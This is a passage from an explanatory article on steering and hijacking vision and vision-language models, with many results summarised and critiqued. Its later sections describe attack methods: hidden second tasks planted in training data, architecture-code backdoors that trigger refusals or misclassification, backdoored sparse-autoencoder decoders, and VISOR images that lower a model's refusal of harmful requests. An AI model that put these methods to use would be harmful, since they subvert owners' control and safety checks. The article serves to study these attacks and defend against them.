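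To fix this, they measure the reconstruction error for each picture and skip steering if the error is too large. This restored the original accuracy on aircraft, where the check blocked almost every change. The check was less reliable on EuroSAT's satellite pictures. Its strictest setting still allowed changes to 54 per cent of them, and accuracy was 30.4 per cent, compared with 31.6 per cent without steering.

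Chatzoudis and colleagues also estimated how much a better choice of features could improve accuracy. They retrieved similar pictures, used the true labels to split them into two groups, and strengthened the features that distinguished the groups. This raised ViT-B/16's accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 21.4 points. The same procedure on ordinary CLIP activations, with no autoencoder, raised it by 20.2 points, so nearly all of the improvement came from the labelled pictures.

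### Changing one part of a picture

A feature with a precise meaning may still affect the wrong part of an image. In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could change a single object in a model's description of a scene. They connected a frozen image encoder to a frozen language model through a small trained layer, the projector. The features, already named, came from an existing autoencoder for the language model. An extra term in the projector's training kept the image tokens in a form that this autoencoder could reconstruct.

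To make the model describe a cat as a dog, the researchers added the dog direction to the tokens of the patches that showed the cat. They did this in the first three layers of the language model, so the image encoder worked as usual. They tested 100 photographs, located the objects with the dataset's bounding boxes, and had another language model judge the descriptions. An edit counted as a clean success if the description changed the object without inventing other details.

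| Method | Image encoder | Removal: clean / with invented details / failed | Replacement: clean / with invented details / failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen patches, in the language model | DINOv2 | 47 / 49 / 4 | 59 / 28 / 13 |
| Chosen patches, in the language model | CLIP | 18 / 4 / 78 | 7 / 4 / 89 |
| Chosen patches, in the encoder (PatchSAE) | CLIP | 5 / 55 / 40 | 34 / 31 / 35 |
| Whole image, in the encoder (VisionSAE) | CLIP | 11 / 84 / 5 | 8 / 49 / 43 |

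DINOv2, which learned from images without captions, did far better than CLIP. Kravets and colleagues attribute the difference to where each encoder stores information. The token that most strongly activated an object's feature lay inside the object's box 92.7 per cent of the time with DINOv2, compared with 20.1 per cent with CLIP. CLIP is trained to match the whole image to its caption, so the token for a patch need not represent what that patch shows. When the researchers steered all of CLIP's tokens to turn a cat into a dog, the model described a person in a blue jacket beside a fence.

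The projector's training mattered as much as the encoder. Without the extra term, 88 removals and 97 replacements failed even with DINOv2. Even with the full method, about half of the removals added something that was not in the picture. After the researchers removed a cat from a couch, for instance, the model described a person in a white shirt and a red scarf sitting there. The language model tends to fill the gap left by a subtracted feature, whereas a replacement gives it something definite to describe.

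### Guiding the encoder with text

*Steerable Visual Representations* (Ruthardt, Gaur and colleagues, 2026) describes SteerViT, which lets a user direct an image encoder with a phrase such as "remote control". The main version keeps DINOv2 and a text encoder frozen. The trained parts are a small network that adapts the text vectors, new attention layers in every second block of DINOv2, and a linear output layer that marks image patches. Together they have about 21 million parameters, a quarter as many as a ViT-B encoder.

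In each new layer, the image tokens $Z$ draw on the text vectors $H$ through attention $A$:

$$Z' = Z + \tanh(a)\,A(Z, H)$$

The learned number $a$ starts at zero, so the encoder initially behaves exactly as before. Training used 2.28 million image-phrase pairs, and the task was to mark the patches that each phrase described.

Ruthardt and colleagues tested DINOv2 and SteerViT by adding small objects to pictures of scenes, such as a fruit bowl in a kitchen, and searching for other pictures with the same object. DINOv2 found one 43.7 per cent of the time and SteerViT 96.0 per cent. SteerViT's score fell by 48.3 points when the text named the wrong object, so it depended on the text. A version that added the text only after the encoder's last block still reached 93.3 per cent, so this test hardly requires changes inside the encoder. Such changes mattered more for recognising a particular object,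 such as one person's mug, where the full model scored 58.1 and the late version 36.6.

SteerViT's features were almost as good as plain DINOv2's for other uses. Linear probes on them averaged 87.7 per cent on three classification tasks, compared with 89.0 for DINOv2. Users can also reduce the text's influence by scaling down $a$. With $a$ at 60 per cent of its learned value, SteerViT slightly exceeded DINOv2's average quality on classification and segmentation and could still be steered well.

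SteerViT also comes closest to performing a new task. Given photographs of factory products and the prompt "the anomaly in the" followed by the object's name, it marked defects with a score of 82.1. Three methods designed for this purpose scored 64.6, 73.3 and 84.5. Marking defects is a new task for DINOv2, which has no output for it, but it depends on 21 million newly trained parameters. Once trained, SteerViT can already mark whatever a phrase describes, so the prompt only selects an existing ability.

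The feature edits in CLIP did not add a new task. Removing the features for blond hair or writing only corrected how CLIP did its original task, and raising the dragon feature to its maximum made CLIP answer "dragon" for every picture.

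## How do model hijacking attacks work?

Removing CLIP's writing features or raising its dragon feature requires control of the running model. A hijacker often has less access but wants to run a complete second task on a model that someone else built or is responsible for. The table compares inference-time hijacking, which leaves the network frozen, with training-time hijacking, which changes the weights.

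| | Inference-time hijacking | Training-time hijacking |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker controls | Queries to the finished model, or the software that reads its responses | Part of the training data, or the whole training run |
| Examples needed for the new task | At least one labelled picture per class | Usually thousands of labelled pictures |
| What stays fixed | The weights and the pictures | The architecture and, if the attack goes well, accuracy on the original task |
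| What the owner could notice | Nothing in the model, but perhaps queries that don't suit the service | Odd training pictures, a small change in accuracy, odd queries |

### Comparing a query with known examples

SnatchML, the inference-time attack by Ghorbel and colleagues, needs no optimisation. The attacker collects reference pictures $x_1^*, \dots, x_m^*$ with known labels $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_m$ in the new task and runs each through the model once. Let $\zeta(x)$ be what the attacker records for a picture $x$. With query-only access this is the list of scores, and with control of the running model it can be the activations of a hidden layer. A new picture gets the label of the closest reference:

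$$y(x) = \ell_p, \qquad p = \arg\min_{i}\ \delta\big(\zeta(x_i^*),\, \zeta(x)\big)$$

where $\delta$ is a measure of distance.

An attacker can use an emotion model's full scores to tell apart people who receive the same label. Suppose the model returns scores for happiness, sadness and surprise. A photograph of Anna gives (3.0, 1.2, 0.4) and one of Ben gives (3.1, 0.3, 1.5), so the model labels both of them happy. A new photograph gives (2.8, 1.0, 0.6), which is also happy. Its distance is about 0.35 from Anna's scores and about 1.18 from Ben's, so the attacker concludes that it shows Anna.

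Accuracy drops when the new task has many more classes than the original one. Ghorbel and colleagues trained networks on between two and ten of the MNIST digits and used them to identify between four and 40 people. Accuracy fell as the number of people per digit class rose, but a ResNet-9 was still more than 80 per cent accurate in one test with five times as many people as digit classes.

Accuracy also depends on how many scores the service returns. In tests on an ImageNet network with three new tasks, accuracy rose with the number of scores and levelled off at about 100 of the 1,000.

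### Identifying people with an emotion-recognition model

For their main example, Ghorbel and colleagues trained four networks to recognise emotions in CK+, a set of 593 video clips of 123 people. They attacked only their own models, which they hosted on Amazon's SageMaker service.

In one test, the attacker tried to identify people from the training data in new pictures of them. Random guessing among the 85 people would be right about 1 per cent of the time. The attacker identified the right person more than 40 per cent of the time using the scores or activations of a small convolutional network. A model trained openly on both emotions and identities reached up to 98 per cent.

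Another test used the Olivetti faces, photographs of 40 people whom the networks had never seen. The small network and a ResNet-9 identified more than 60 per cent of them, while MobileNet and a vision transformer did worse. But a later table in the same paper gives lower figures for what appear to be the same tests. For the small network, it lists 33 per cent on CK+ and 56 per cent on Olivetti with hidden activations, and 30 per cent on CK+ and 32 per cent on Olivetti with scores.

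When the attacker had only pictures of neutral expressions for reference, as on a passport, accuracy with the small network was close to 100 per cent. But one of the two datasets contains just nine celebrities, and an image generator had made their emotional pictures from the neutral ones. The other consists of 47 computer-generated faces. Matching an edited copy to its original is much easier than matching a camera image to an old passport photograph, so these results are weak evidence of how well the attack would work in real surveillance.

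Other personal attributes were harder to infer. Using the scores of models trained to estimate age, SnatchML identified the correct ethnic group out of five 32 to 38 per cent of the time and the correct gender 55 to 61 per cent of the time. Models trained on both tasks reached 70 to 76 per cent for ethnic group and 85 to 88 per cent for gender. Ghorbel and colleagues compare their results with uniform guessing, which would be right 20 and 50 per cent of the time. This baseline is too low if some groups are larger than others, because always naming the largest group would do better.

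In a medical example, the original task was to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and the new task was to tell viral from bacterial infections. The two scores from a ResNet-9 were enough to tell the infections apart about 76 per cent of the time, compared with only 54 per cent for MobileNet and the small network.

### Unrelated tasks and random weights

SnatchML also works with networks trained on tasks unrelated to the new one. The next table combines several results from Ghorbel and colleagues. Each cell gives the accuracy with the scores (the paper's "logit" column), then the accuracy with hidden activations ("Fv", for feature vector).

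| Network | Trained on | MNIST (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | CK+ emotions (%) | CK+ people (%) | Olivetti people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | – | 10 | 1 | 16.6 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 91 / 93 | 20 / 23 | 60 / 56 | 63 / 65 | 87 / 91 |
| MobileNet | ImageNet | 85 / 86 | 14 / 15 | 53 / 48 | 57 / 68 | 73 / 76 |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 62 / 91 | 6 / 13 | 48 / 48 | 45 / 65 | 64 / 94 |
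| MobileNet | CIFAR-10 | 57 / 58 | 6 / 7 | 51 / 44 | 49 / 49 | 43 / 49 |
| MobileNet | CK+ emotions | – | – | – | 15 / 18 | 7 / 8 |
| Small network | CK+ emotions | – | – | – | 30 / 33 | 32 / 56 |
| Small network | Probably nothing | 30 / 80 | 2.3 / 5 | 42 / 48 | 47 / 67 | – |

The ImageNet networks do very well on handwritten digits but poorly on CIFAR-100, even though its everyday objects are much closer to ImageNet's own categories. The ease of the new task therefore seems to matter more than its similarity to the original one. Seeing only the scores lowers the attacker's accuracy little with ImageNet networks, which return 1,000 scores. A network trained on CIFAR-10 returns only ten, and when that network is a ResNet-50, seeing only the scores lowers accuracy by about 30 points on both MNIST and Olivetti.

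The table also casts doubt on Ghorbel and colleagues' explanation for the emotion example. They suggest that an emotion model learns more than its task requires, including traces of identity. Yet ImageNet networks, which were not trained to recognise faces, identify people far better than the emotion models do. The comparison is not exact, because the tests may have used different numbers of reference pictures, but identification does not seem to depend on anything specific to emotion training.

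The paper contradicts itself about the last row. The caption describes a network with random weights, but the column headings read "Trained on CK+". The numbers support the caption. When trained on CK+ emotions, the same small network recognises about 95 per cent of them, and comparing its activations should also separate the emotions well. An accuracy of 48 per cent suggests that the network had no such training. If so, random weights identified people better than weights trained on emotions, at 67 per cent compared with 33 or 40 per cent.

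Ghorbel and colleagues explain the results on unrelated tasks with random projection. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma says that a suitable random matrix $A$ can reduce a set of points to far fewer dimensions while roughly preserving all the distances between them:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\lVert u-v\rVert^2 \;\leq\; \lVert Au-Av\rVert^2 \;\leq\; (1+\varepsilon)\lVert u-v\rVert^2$$

If a picture's squared distances from two references are 4 and 9 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the first is at most 4.4 after projection and the second is at least 8.1, so the closer reference stays closer. The lemma covers only linear projections, and Ghorbel and colleagues acknowledge that it can't rigorously explain how a nonlinear network behaves. They also cite a proof that random networks shrink distances between similar inputs more than distances between dissimilar ones, which could make classes easier to separate.

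This explanation makes the attack less impressive, because to the extent that a network preserves distances between pictures, the attacker could compare the pictures directly, without the network. Classifying MNIST digits by comparing their raw pixels with the 60,000 training digits is about 97 per cent accurate, better than any network in the table. The paper reports neither a pixel baseline nor the number of reference pictures used in these tests, so it is unclear how much the hijacked network contributes.

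Hijacking a model with a different type of data gave weak results in one test. Networks trained to classify heartbeats correctly identified which of ten digits was spoken 23 to 26 per cent of the time. The right digit was among their top five choices in 61 to 64 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

Larger models may be easier to hijack. When Ghorbel and colleagues widened the layers of their emotion models, identification usually improved, by up to 13 per cent for the small network and 6 per cent for MobileNet. They see this as evidence that spare capacity makes a model vulnerable. But a wider layer also gives the attacker more numbers to compare, which could produce the same trend even if the network learned nothing extra.

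### Is this more than a linear probe?

Technically, SnatchML is a nearest-neighbour classifier on a frozen network's outputs or activations. With a single reference per class and ordinary Euclidean distance, it is even a linear classifier. Let $z = \zeta(x)$ be the values for the new picture and $r_c$ those for the reference of class $c$. Then

$$\lVert z - r_c\rVert^2 = \lVert z\rVert^2 - 2\,r_c^\top z + \lVert r_c\rVert^2$$

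The first term is the same for every class, so the closest reference is the one with the largest value of

$$r_c^\top z - \tfrac12 \lVert r_c\rVert^2$$

Like a linear probe, this is a weighted sum plus a constant, but the weights come directly from one reference picture instead of from training. It is also a simpler version of YORO's rule that uses one picture instead of the class average and doesn't correct for how the scores vary together.

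An attacker with enough labelled pictures can therefore do better by training a classifier than by comparing distances. Ghorbel and colleagues tested this with a neural network. In the test on people from the emotion models' training data, it raised accuracy from 29 to 84 per cent for the small network, from 21 to 41 for ResNet-9 and from 24 to 65 for MobileNet. With models trained to recognise gender, accuracy on ethnicity rose from 28 or 29 per cent to between 44 and 51. The improvement was smaller for pneumonia, with a gain of only one percentage point for MobileNet.

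Inferring private attributes from a frozen model also predates SnatchML. According to Ghorbel and colleagues, Congzheng Song and Vitaly Shmatikov described it in 2019 as "overlearning", using a separate classifier trained on a model's internal representations. SnatchML requires less of the attacker, who can use only the model's scores and very few labelled pictures, without training anything. The method is standard, and the paper mainly adds a description of who could misuse it and how little they would need.

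### Disguising a second task as training data

In the training-time attack by Salem and colleagues, the attacker adds pictures to the training set, for example in a project that collects data from many parties. Each picture belongs to the hidden task but carries one of the original labels, which the attacker assigns using a table. A handwritten 3 might be labeled "cat". After training, the attacker submits a new handwritten digit, and if the model outputs "cat", the attacker reads it as a 3.

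Raw digits among photographs of cats and ships would be easy to spot, so the attacker first disguises them. A separate network, the Camouflager, blends each hidden-task picture with an ordinary one. It is trained to keep the blend's pixels close to those of the ordinary picture and its features, as measured by another pretrained network, close to those of the hidden-task picture. The blend looks roughly like a normal photograph to a person, but the classifier being trained can still learn the hidden class from it. To use the hijacked model later, the attacker has to disguise every new picture in the same way.

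Salem and colleagues also want the hijacked model to fail on undisguised pictures from the hidden task, so that nobody discovers that task by chance. Their models classified about 10 per cent of undisguised digits correctly, the same as guessing.

The table shows results for ResNet-18 classifiers. The CelebA task sorts celebrity faces into eight classes by make-up, smile and open mouth. "No disguise" means the attacker adds the hidden-task pictures unchanged.

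| Original task | Hidden task | Original task, clean model (%) | Original task, hijacked model (%) | Hidden task, disguised (%) | Hidden task, no disguise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST | 89.7 | 89.2 | 99.0 | 99.5 |
| CelebA | MNIST | 80.4 | 81.6 | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 89.7 | 85.9 | 73.7 | 80.0 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 80.4 | 84.2 | 56.8 or 58.6 | 86.8 |

The paper gives both figures for the last hidden task. It attributes the 73.7 per cent to the wrong pair of tasks in one passage, which also appears in the version that Salem and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2022. The other sections match the table.

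Digits are easy to hide because they differ so much from photographs. When both tasks involve colour photographs, the blend tends to keep too many features of the ordinary picture. Salem and colleagues therefore added a third goal to the Camouflager's training, to push the blend's features away from those of the ordinary picture. This raised accuracy on faces hidden in a CIFAR-10 model from 65.7 to 73.7 per cent. The disguise still lowers accuracy, most of all in the last row, where the drop is almost 30 points.

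Hijacking has a small but not always negligible effect on the original task. A drop of 3.8 points on CIFAR-10 could make an owner suspicious if they knew what accuracy to expect. On CelebA, accuracy went up, which Salem and colleagues attribute to the additional data acting as a regulariser.

A more serious obstacle for the attacker is the amount of data needed, because few contributors to a shared dataset supply a quarter of it or more. The main tests used 40,000 disguised pictures, which is 44 per cent of the combined training set when the original task is CIFAR-10. For digits, 10,000 pictures (17 per cent) worked just as well. For faces, halving the number to 20,000 lowered accuracy from 73.7 to 63.2 per cent.

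The disguise is also imperfect, and Salem and colleagues acknowledge that the blends contain visible, unnatural artefacts. They measured how far each picture is from the nearest ordinary one. Disguising digits as CIFAR-10 pictures reduced this distance by 45 per cent, from 0.93 to 0.51. (They state 82 per cent, which is how much larger the distance is without the disguise.)

The attacker doesn't need to know the target's architecture. The attack also worked on GoogLeNet and VGG16, with more than 99 per cent accuracy on hidden digits and 70 per cent on hidden faces. A Camouflager built for CIFAR-10 could be reused on a CIFAR-100 model. But accuracy on hidden digits fell to 80.7 per cent when a different network was used to measure features.

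When the hidden task has more classes than the original task, a single output can't distinguish them all. Salem and colleagues tried querying the model twice, once to identify a group of classes and once to identify the class within that group, but accuracy fell below 30 per cent.

### More classes, other kinds of data and fewer samples

*CAMH* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2024) removes the limit on classes but requires the attacker to control the entire training run. The attacker could be a contractor who trains a model for a company, or someone who uploads a model to a public marketplace. The victim never inspects the hidden task's pictures, so the attacker doesn't need to disguise them.

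The attacker trains the model on both tasks, using two secret additions: a fixed pattern added to every hidden-task picture, and a linear layer that turns the model's original scores into answers for the hidden task. Input reprogramming has the same two parts, a program and a learned label mapping, but here the weights are also trained to work with them. The published model looks like an ordinary classifier because it doesn't include the extra layer.

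The secret layer gets around the limit on classes by using the full list of scores, so this attack works only if the service returns all of them. The attack by Salem and colleagues needs only the labels.

*CAMH* reports its results as ratios rather than accuracies. In one test, a ResNet-18's original task was to recognise traffic signs and its hidden task was to recognise photographed house numbers. On house numbers, it achieved 94.2 per cent of the accuracy of a clean model trained only for that task. The clean model gets 95.5 per cent right, so the hijacked model's actual accuracy was about 90 per cent. With the tasks reversed, so that the hidden task had 43 classes and the original had ten, the ratio was 85 per cent and the actual accuracy about 79 per cent. The models kept 99.5 and 98.6 per cent of their accuracy on the original task, respectively.

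The attack was weaker when traffic signs were hidden in a model for handwritten digits. He and colleagues report a ratio somewhat above 60 per cent for this pairing, and a deeper network, ResNet-34, raised the ratio by nearly ten points. In another test, with digits as the original task and house numbers as the hidden one, they removed the pattern and the secret layer. The ratio fell only from 94.7 to 92.2 per cent on ResNet-18 and from 93.3 to 88.4 per cent on ResNet-34. When the two tasks have the same number of classes, most of the success comes from training one network on both.

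*Vera Verto* (Zhang, Salem and colleagues, 2024) drops the requirement that both tasks use the same kind of data, and hides a text task in an image classifier. A language model turns each text into vectors, and another network blends these into an ordinary picture. As in the original attack, the attacker only has to add pictures to the training data, and the hidden task can't have more classes than the classifier's original task.

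The hidden tasks were to sort Chinese news articles into five topics and Yelp reviews into five star ratings. The original tasks were to classify images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and STL-10, another set of everyday photographs. The hijacked models correctly classified 94 or 95 per cent of the news articles and 65 to 68 per cent of the reviews. Their accuracy on the original tasks fell by less than two percentage points.

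The attack relies mainly on the language model to understand the text. The victim's image classifier only has to recognise which of five kinds of signal a picture contains. Zhang and colleagues fine-tune the language model on the hidden task before making the pictures, and the attacker runs it on every new text. An attacker who already has such a language model could classify the texts without the victim, so the attack saves little computation. It makes more sense for someone who wants the answers to come from another party's model.

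In March 2026, Shi and colleagues published Osmosis Distillation, an attack that needs far fewer samples than the tens of thousands that Salem and colleagues used, because it hides the second task in compact synthetic datasets that stand in for much larger ones in training. However, the attacker may control a larger share of the data, because a victim who fine-tunes a model only on the downloaded set gets every training picture from the attacker.

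## What are the consequences for security and control?

### When would stolen computation pay?

Elsayed and colleagues worried mainly about attackers getting free computing, as in their captcha example. Whether this is a realistic threat depends on prices. Suppose an attacker wants to classify $N$ pictures. A freely available model on a rented machine costs $c$ per picture, a query to someone else's service costs $p$, and learning a program for the service costs $T$ more than adapting the free model. The service is cheaper only if

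$$N(c - p) > T$$

If a query costs more than running the free model, no number of pictures will make up for it.

Earlier experiments give a rough idea of both costs. The most expensive server that Salem and colleagues considered cost $2.44 an hour, and ViT-L/16 processed about 80 images a second in the activation-prompt experiments. At that price and speed, 1,000 pictures would cost less than one cent. The AReS experiments used Clarifai's paid service, which charged about 20 cents for what appear to be 160 training pictures, or $1.25 per 1,000. The service was therefore more than 100 times as expensive per picture, although the figures come from different years and machines. A paying customer would lose money by using such a service in place of a free model.

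Theft can therefore save money only if the attacker avoids the bill, for example with a free allowance or a stolen account. Even then, the attacker would save less than ten dollars per million pictures. The 1,750 dollars a month that Salem and colleagues calculated is the price of running a server around the clock. To save that much, an attacker would have to send the service about 200 million pictures a month, which the service's owner would probably notice.

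A thief would gain more from access to a larger model, but many large models accept written instructions, so a thief with a stolen account could just ask the model to do the new task. The experiments are also weak evidence of theft in practice, because Ghorbel and colleagues attacked models they had trained and hosted themselves, and Tsai and colleagues paid for the commercial services they reprogrammed. Attackers may be motivated less by saving money than by making someone else look responsible.

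### What can an approved model reveal?

An emotion-recognition model that also identifies people is a clear example of a model approved for one purpose serving a more intrusive one. However, anyone who has the pictures could identify people better with ordinary face recognition software, so the emotion model adds little to what a camera operator can already do. The risk is greater if the operator may install only approved software, because an inspector would find only that software on the system. The risk also matters if a company deletes the pictures but keeps the model's scores, believing they are anonymous, because anyone who obtained the scores could try to match them to known people.

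Models can also reveal information about their training data. In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular example was in that data. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, learning that someone's scan was included would reveal their diagnosis.

Huang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Repromia*, use input reprogramming for this purpose. Models often respond slightly differently to examples they have trained on, and the method, ReproMIA, learns a pattern that makes this difference larger. The attacker needs some examples that are known to have been in the training data of a model similar to the target, and some that are known not to have been. If $x$ stands for the first kind and $z$ for the second, the pattern is

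$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\phi\big(s(x\oplus\delta) - s(z\oplus\delta)\big)\big]$$

where $\oplus$ combines an example with the pattern, $s$ turns the model's response into a single score, and $\phi$ is an increasing function. The attacker then adds the finished pattern to a new example, queries the target model and compares the score with a threshold. The pattern is a program, and the threshold gives the output its new meaning, "seen in training" or "not seen".

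Huang and colleagues tested this on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Their score measures how closely the model's noise estimates at two of these steps agree. With the pattern added, the estimates should stay close for pictures the model was trained on and diverge for others.

In the table, AUC is the chance that the attack ranks a random training picture above a random non-training picture, so guessing gives 50 per cent. The "found" columns give the share of training pictures that the attack identifies when it wrongly flags 1 per cent of non-training pictures.

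| Model and pictures | Best earlier attack, AUC (%) | ReproMIA, AUC (%) | Best earlier attack, found (%) | ReproMIA, found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM, CIFAR-10 | 88.3 | 92.8 | 31.1 | 34.1 |
| DDPM, Tiny-ImageNet | 89.6 | 94.1 | 28.6 | 37.7 |
| DDPM, CIFAR-100 | 87.8 | 91.0 | 22.1 | 26.1 |
| Stable Diffusion, LAION-5B | 71.7 | 76.2 | 16.8 | 31.5 |

The attack needs only two queries per picture, but its results are less reliable than they may appear from the table. If someone checked 100,000 pictures, of which 1,000 were in Stable Diffusion's training data, the attack would correctly flag 315 of those 1,000 and wrongly flag 990 of the other 99,000. Only about one in four flagged pictures would be a training picture.

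Attackers may also lack the access they need. Huang and colleagues assume that the attacker can query the model but not see inside it. Their diffusion attack still needs the model's noise estimates, but a public image service normally returns only the finished picture. They acknowledge that the method needs detailed outputs and examples whose membership is known.

The results on language models are mixed. On WikiMIA, a set of Wikipedia texts, ReproMIA found between 4 and 21 percentage points more training texts than the next best attack, depending on text length. But WikiMIA labels texts as seen or unseen by date, so a learned pattern may detect a text's age rather than whether the model was trained on it. On MIMIR, where seen and unseen texts come from the same sources, ReproMIA's average AUC was only 0.8 to 1.5 points higher than the next best attack's, and most attacks did little better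 than guessing.

The WikiMIA test also seems to be small. In one set of results, every detection rate is a multiple of 1/61, which suggests that the test included only 61 training texts. When Huang and colleagues added random noise to the outputs of one model, OPT, the detection rate rose from 21 to 39 per cent. Noise should not normally help an attacker, so the rise is probably due to chance.

ReproMIA may be more useful to a model's owner than to an outsider, because the owner has the full outputs and knows which examples were in the training data. The owner can use it to check whether the model has memorised private records, or whether an attempt to make it forget some of them has worked.

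### Who is responsible when the purpose changes?

The European Union's AI Act places most of its duties for high-risk systems on the provider, normally the company that puts the system on the market. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a user or other third party becomes the provider if they change the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

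This rule depends on the system's purpose and does not mention weights, so it can apply to a frozen network. Suppose a company buys a model for sorting holiday photographs and trains a program that makes the model assess job applicants from their pictures. If this use is high-risk, the company becomes the provider and takes on its duties, even though the model file has not changed.

The original provider is then no longer the provider of that system, but must still help the new provider. This includes handing over technical documentation, explaining known limitations and giving access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that the system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, so providers have good reason to include such a statement routinely. A customer who changes the purpose anyway must then show, without the original provider's help,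 that the model is suitable for a task that provider never tested.

The emotion-recognition example is more complicated because the original system may already be high-risk. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists biometrics among the high-risk areas. Article 25 makes a third party the provider of an already high-risk system if they put their own name on it or make a "substantial modification" to it. It does not specify whether a new way of reading an unchanged model's scores counts as one. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported in June that the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on this.

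None of these duties apply yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the 2026 amendments set new dates for the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, the third of which contains Article 25. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), these sections will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws from 2 August 2028.

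Even when it applies, Article 25 will settle only who has the provider's duties under the Act, not who pays damages or who has committed a crime when an outsider uses a hijacked service illegally. It also does little about secret misuse, because someone who tracks minorities with an emotion model is unlikely to register as the provider of a new system. An owner blamed for an outsider's actions would need evidence such as query records, since the frozen model contains no trace of those actions.

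### Hidden steering in downloaded components

Activation steering normally requires control of the running model. An attacker without that control can hide the steering in something the model's user downloads.

*Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026) shows how this could work with a shared model. Such models often come with code that defines their architecture. The attacker changes this code before publication so that the model adds a steering vector to a hidden layer whenever a trigger word appears in the text. The attacker does not need to poison the training data, retrain the weights or see the victim's prompts.

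When a question contained the trigger word, LLaVA-1.5 refused to answer 98.7 and 99.8 per cent of the time in two test sets, and Qwen3-VL refused every time. In another test, both models classified every harmful image as harmless. Their accuracy without the trigger was unchanged.

The attack did more visible damage to image search. The share of top results showing women rose from 15.2 to 65.1 per cent, but the share of searches that returned the right picture first fell from 34.8 to 11.7 per cent.

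Briglia and colleagues tested whether people would notice the change by giving 14 machine learning practitioners the original and altered code for two models. The reviewers had 15 minutes to choose the version they preferred for each model. They chose the altered one in 18 of 28 cases, and nobody raised a security concern. After a warning and five more minutes, one person found the hidden steering in one of the models. The group was small, mostly PhD students, and had little time, but they had an advantage over most users because they received exactly the files that mattered.

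An attacker who can get a victim to run altered code can often do worse than steer a model, such as steal files, so this attack gives them no new access. Its main advantage is that it is hard to notice, because the learned weights stay the same, and so do the results of ordinary tests that don't contain the trigger.

*Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) shows that the altered component can also be a sparse autoencoder. In the paper's threat model, someone downloads an autoencoder to interpret or steer a language model and passes the autoencoder's reconstructed activations to the model's later layers. The attacker has retrained only the decoder, so the language model is untouched and the autoencoder still detects the same features in any given activation.

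As a harmless test, Ahlers and colleagues made three language models add a line that prints "Hello World" to the programs they wrote. The median success rate across layers was between 88 and 92 per cent, depending on the model. The autoencoder's reconstruction error rose by at most 4.2 per cent at the nine layers where they checked its quality. But one standard measure showed a clear problem at one layer of Qwen3, where the share of the model's performance that the autoencoder preserved fell from 77 to 60 per cent. This measure changed by about half a point or less on the other two models.

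These experiments did not include vision models, although researchers use autoencoders with CLIP in much the same way. The attack also depends on how people use the autoencoder. If $x$ is the original activation, $f$ the detected features, $f'$ the features after editing and $D$ the decoder, a user who adds the reconstruction error back passes on

$$x' = D(f') + \big(x - D(f)\big)$$

If the user edits nothing, $f'$ equals $f$ and the model receives exactly $x$, so the altered decoder has no effect. The decoder can therefore cause harm only through the features that the user changes.

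### An image that imitates a steering vector

Attackers may be able to steer a model without tampering with any component. *VISOR* (Phute and Balakrishnan, 2025) searches for an image that produces nearly the same hidden activations as adding a steering vector. The attacker needs a copy of the model to learn the image, but afterwards only has to submit it with a question. The main practical limit on steering was the need to control the running model, and this method removes it.

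The table shows attempts to make two open vision-language models refuse fewer harmful requests and agree less readily with users. Each model chose between two prepared answers, and the score is the average probability, in per cent, that it gave to the answer that refused the request or agreed with the user. All the methods were meant to lower the score.

| Behaviour and model | No steering | System prompt | Steering vector | Image |
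|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, LLaVA-1.5 | 64.3 | 69.8 | 33.4 | 41.7 |
| Refusal, Idefics2 | 52.0 | 56.5 | 30.0 | 23.1 |
| Agreement, LLaVA-1.5 | 69.1 | 67.4 | 39.4 | 39.3 |
| Agreement, Idefics2 | 75.5 | 75.9 | 36.7 | 39.4 |

The images worked about as well as the steering vectors and much better than written instructions, and they lowered accuracy on 14,000 unrelated questions by at most 0.1 points. Another image made Idefics2 more cautious, raising its refusal score from 52.0 to 94.0. A customer who can't change a hosted model's activations could therefore, in principle, use an image as a safeguard.

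A change in preference between two prepared answers does not show what a model would write in a real conversation. The images also work poorly on models they were not made for. In *VISOR++* (Balakrishnan and Phute, 2025), a single image lowered the refusal scores of both models it was made for, to 35.3 and 29.0. It lowered the scores of seven other models by at most 4.8 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score did not change, and GPT-4 Turbo's fell by 0.7 points, about one of the 128 test questions. All of these models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

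Balakrishnan and Phute let the pixels take any value, so the image may not look like an ordinary photograph, and a person might notice it. Developers who publish their weights still face a risk, because anyone can use those weights to optimize an image for the hosted version of the same model.

### Why testing the stated task is not enough

A standard evaluation gives a model ordinary examples of its original task and counts the right answers. It does not measure what happens when someone adds a pattern to the input, changes an activation or reads the outputs differently. A model's score on its original task, whether good or bad, therefore does not limit what else the model can do. For example, Ghorbel and colleagues identified people using a network that was probably untrained.

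An evaluator can test directly for the uses that would do the most harm. For an emotion model, this could mean training a classifier to identify people from the outputs a user would see. If the classifier succeeds, the misuse is possible, but a failure doesn't rule it out, because a better method may still work. For example, a trained classifier identified far more people than SnatchML's simple comparison of distances did.

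A high score can also overstate what the model has learned. Even random networks preserve much of the information in a picture, so the score may be high because the task is easy. The evaluator should therefore run the same test on the raw pictures and with freely available software. If these work just as well, restricting the model will do little to protect people whose pictures the attacker already has.

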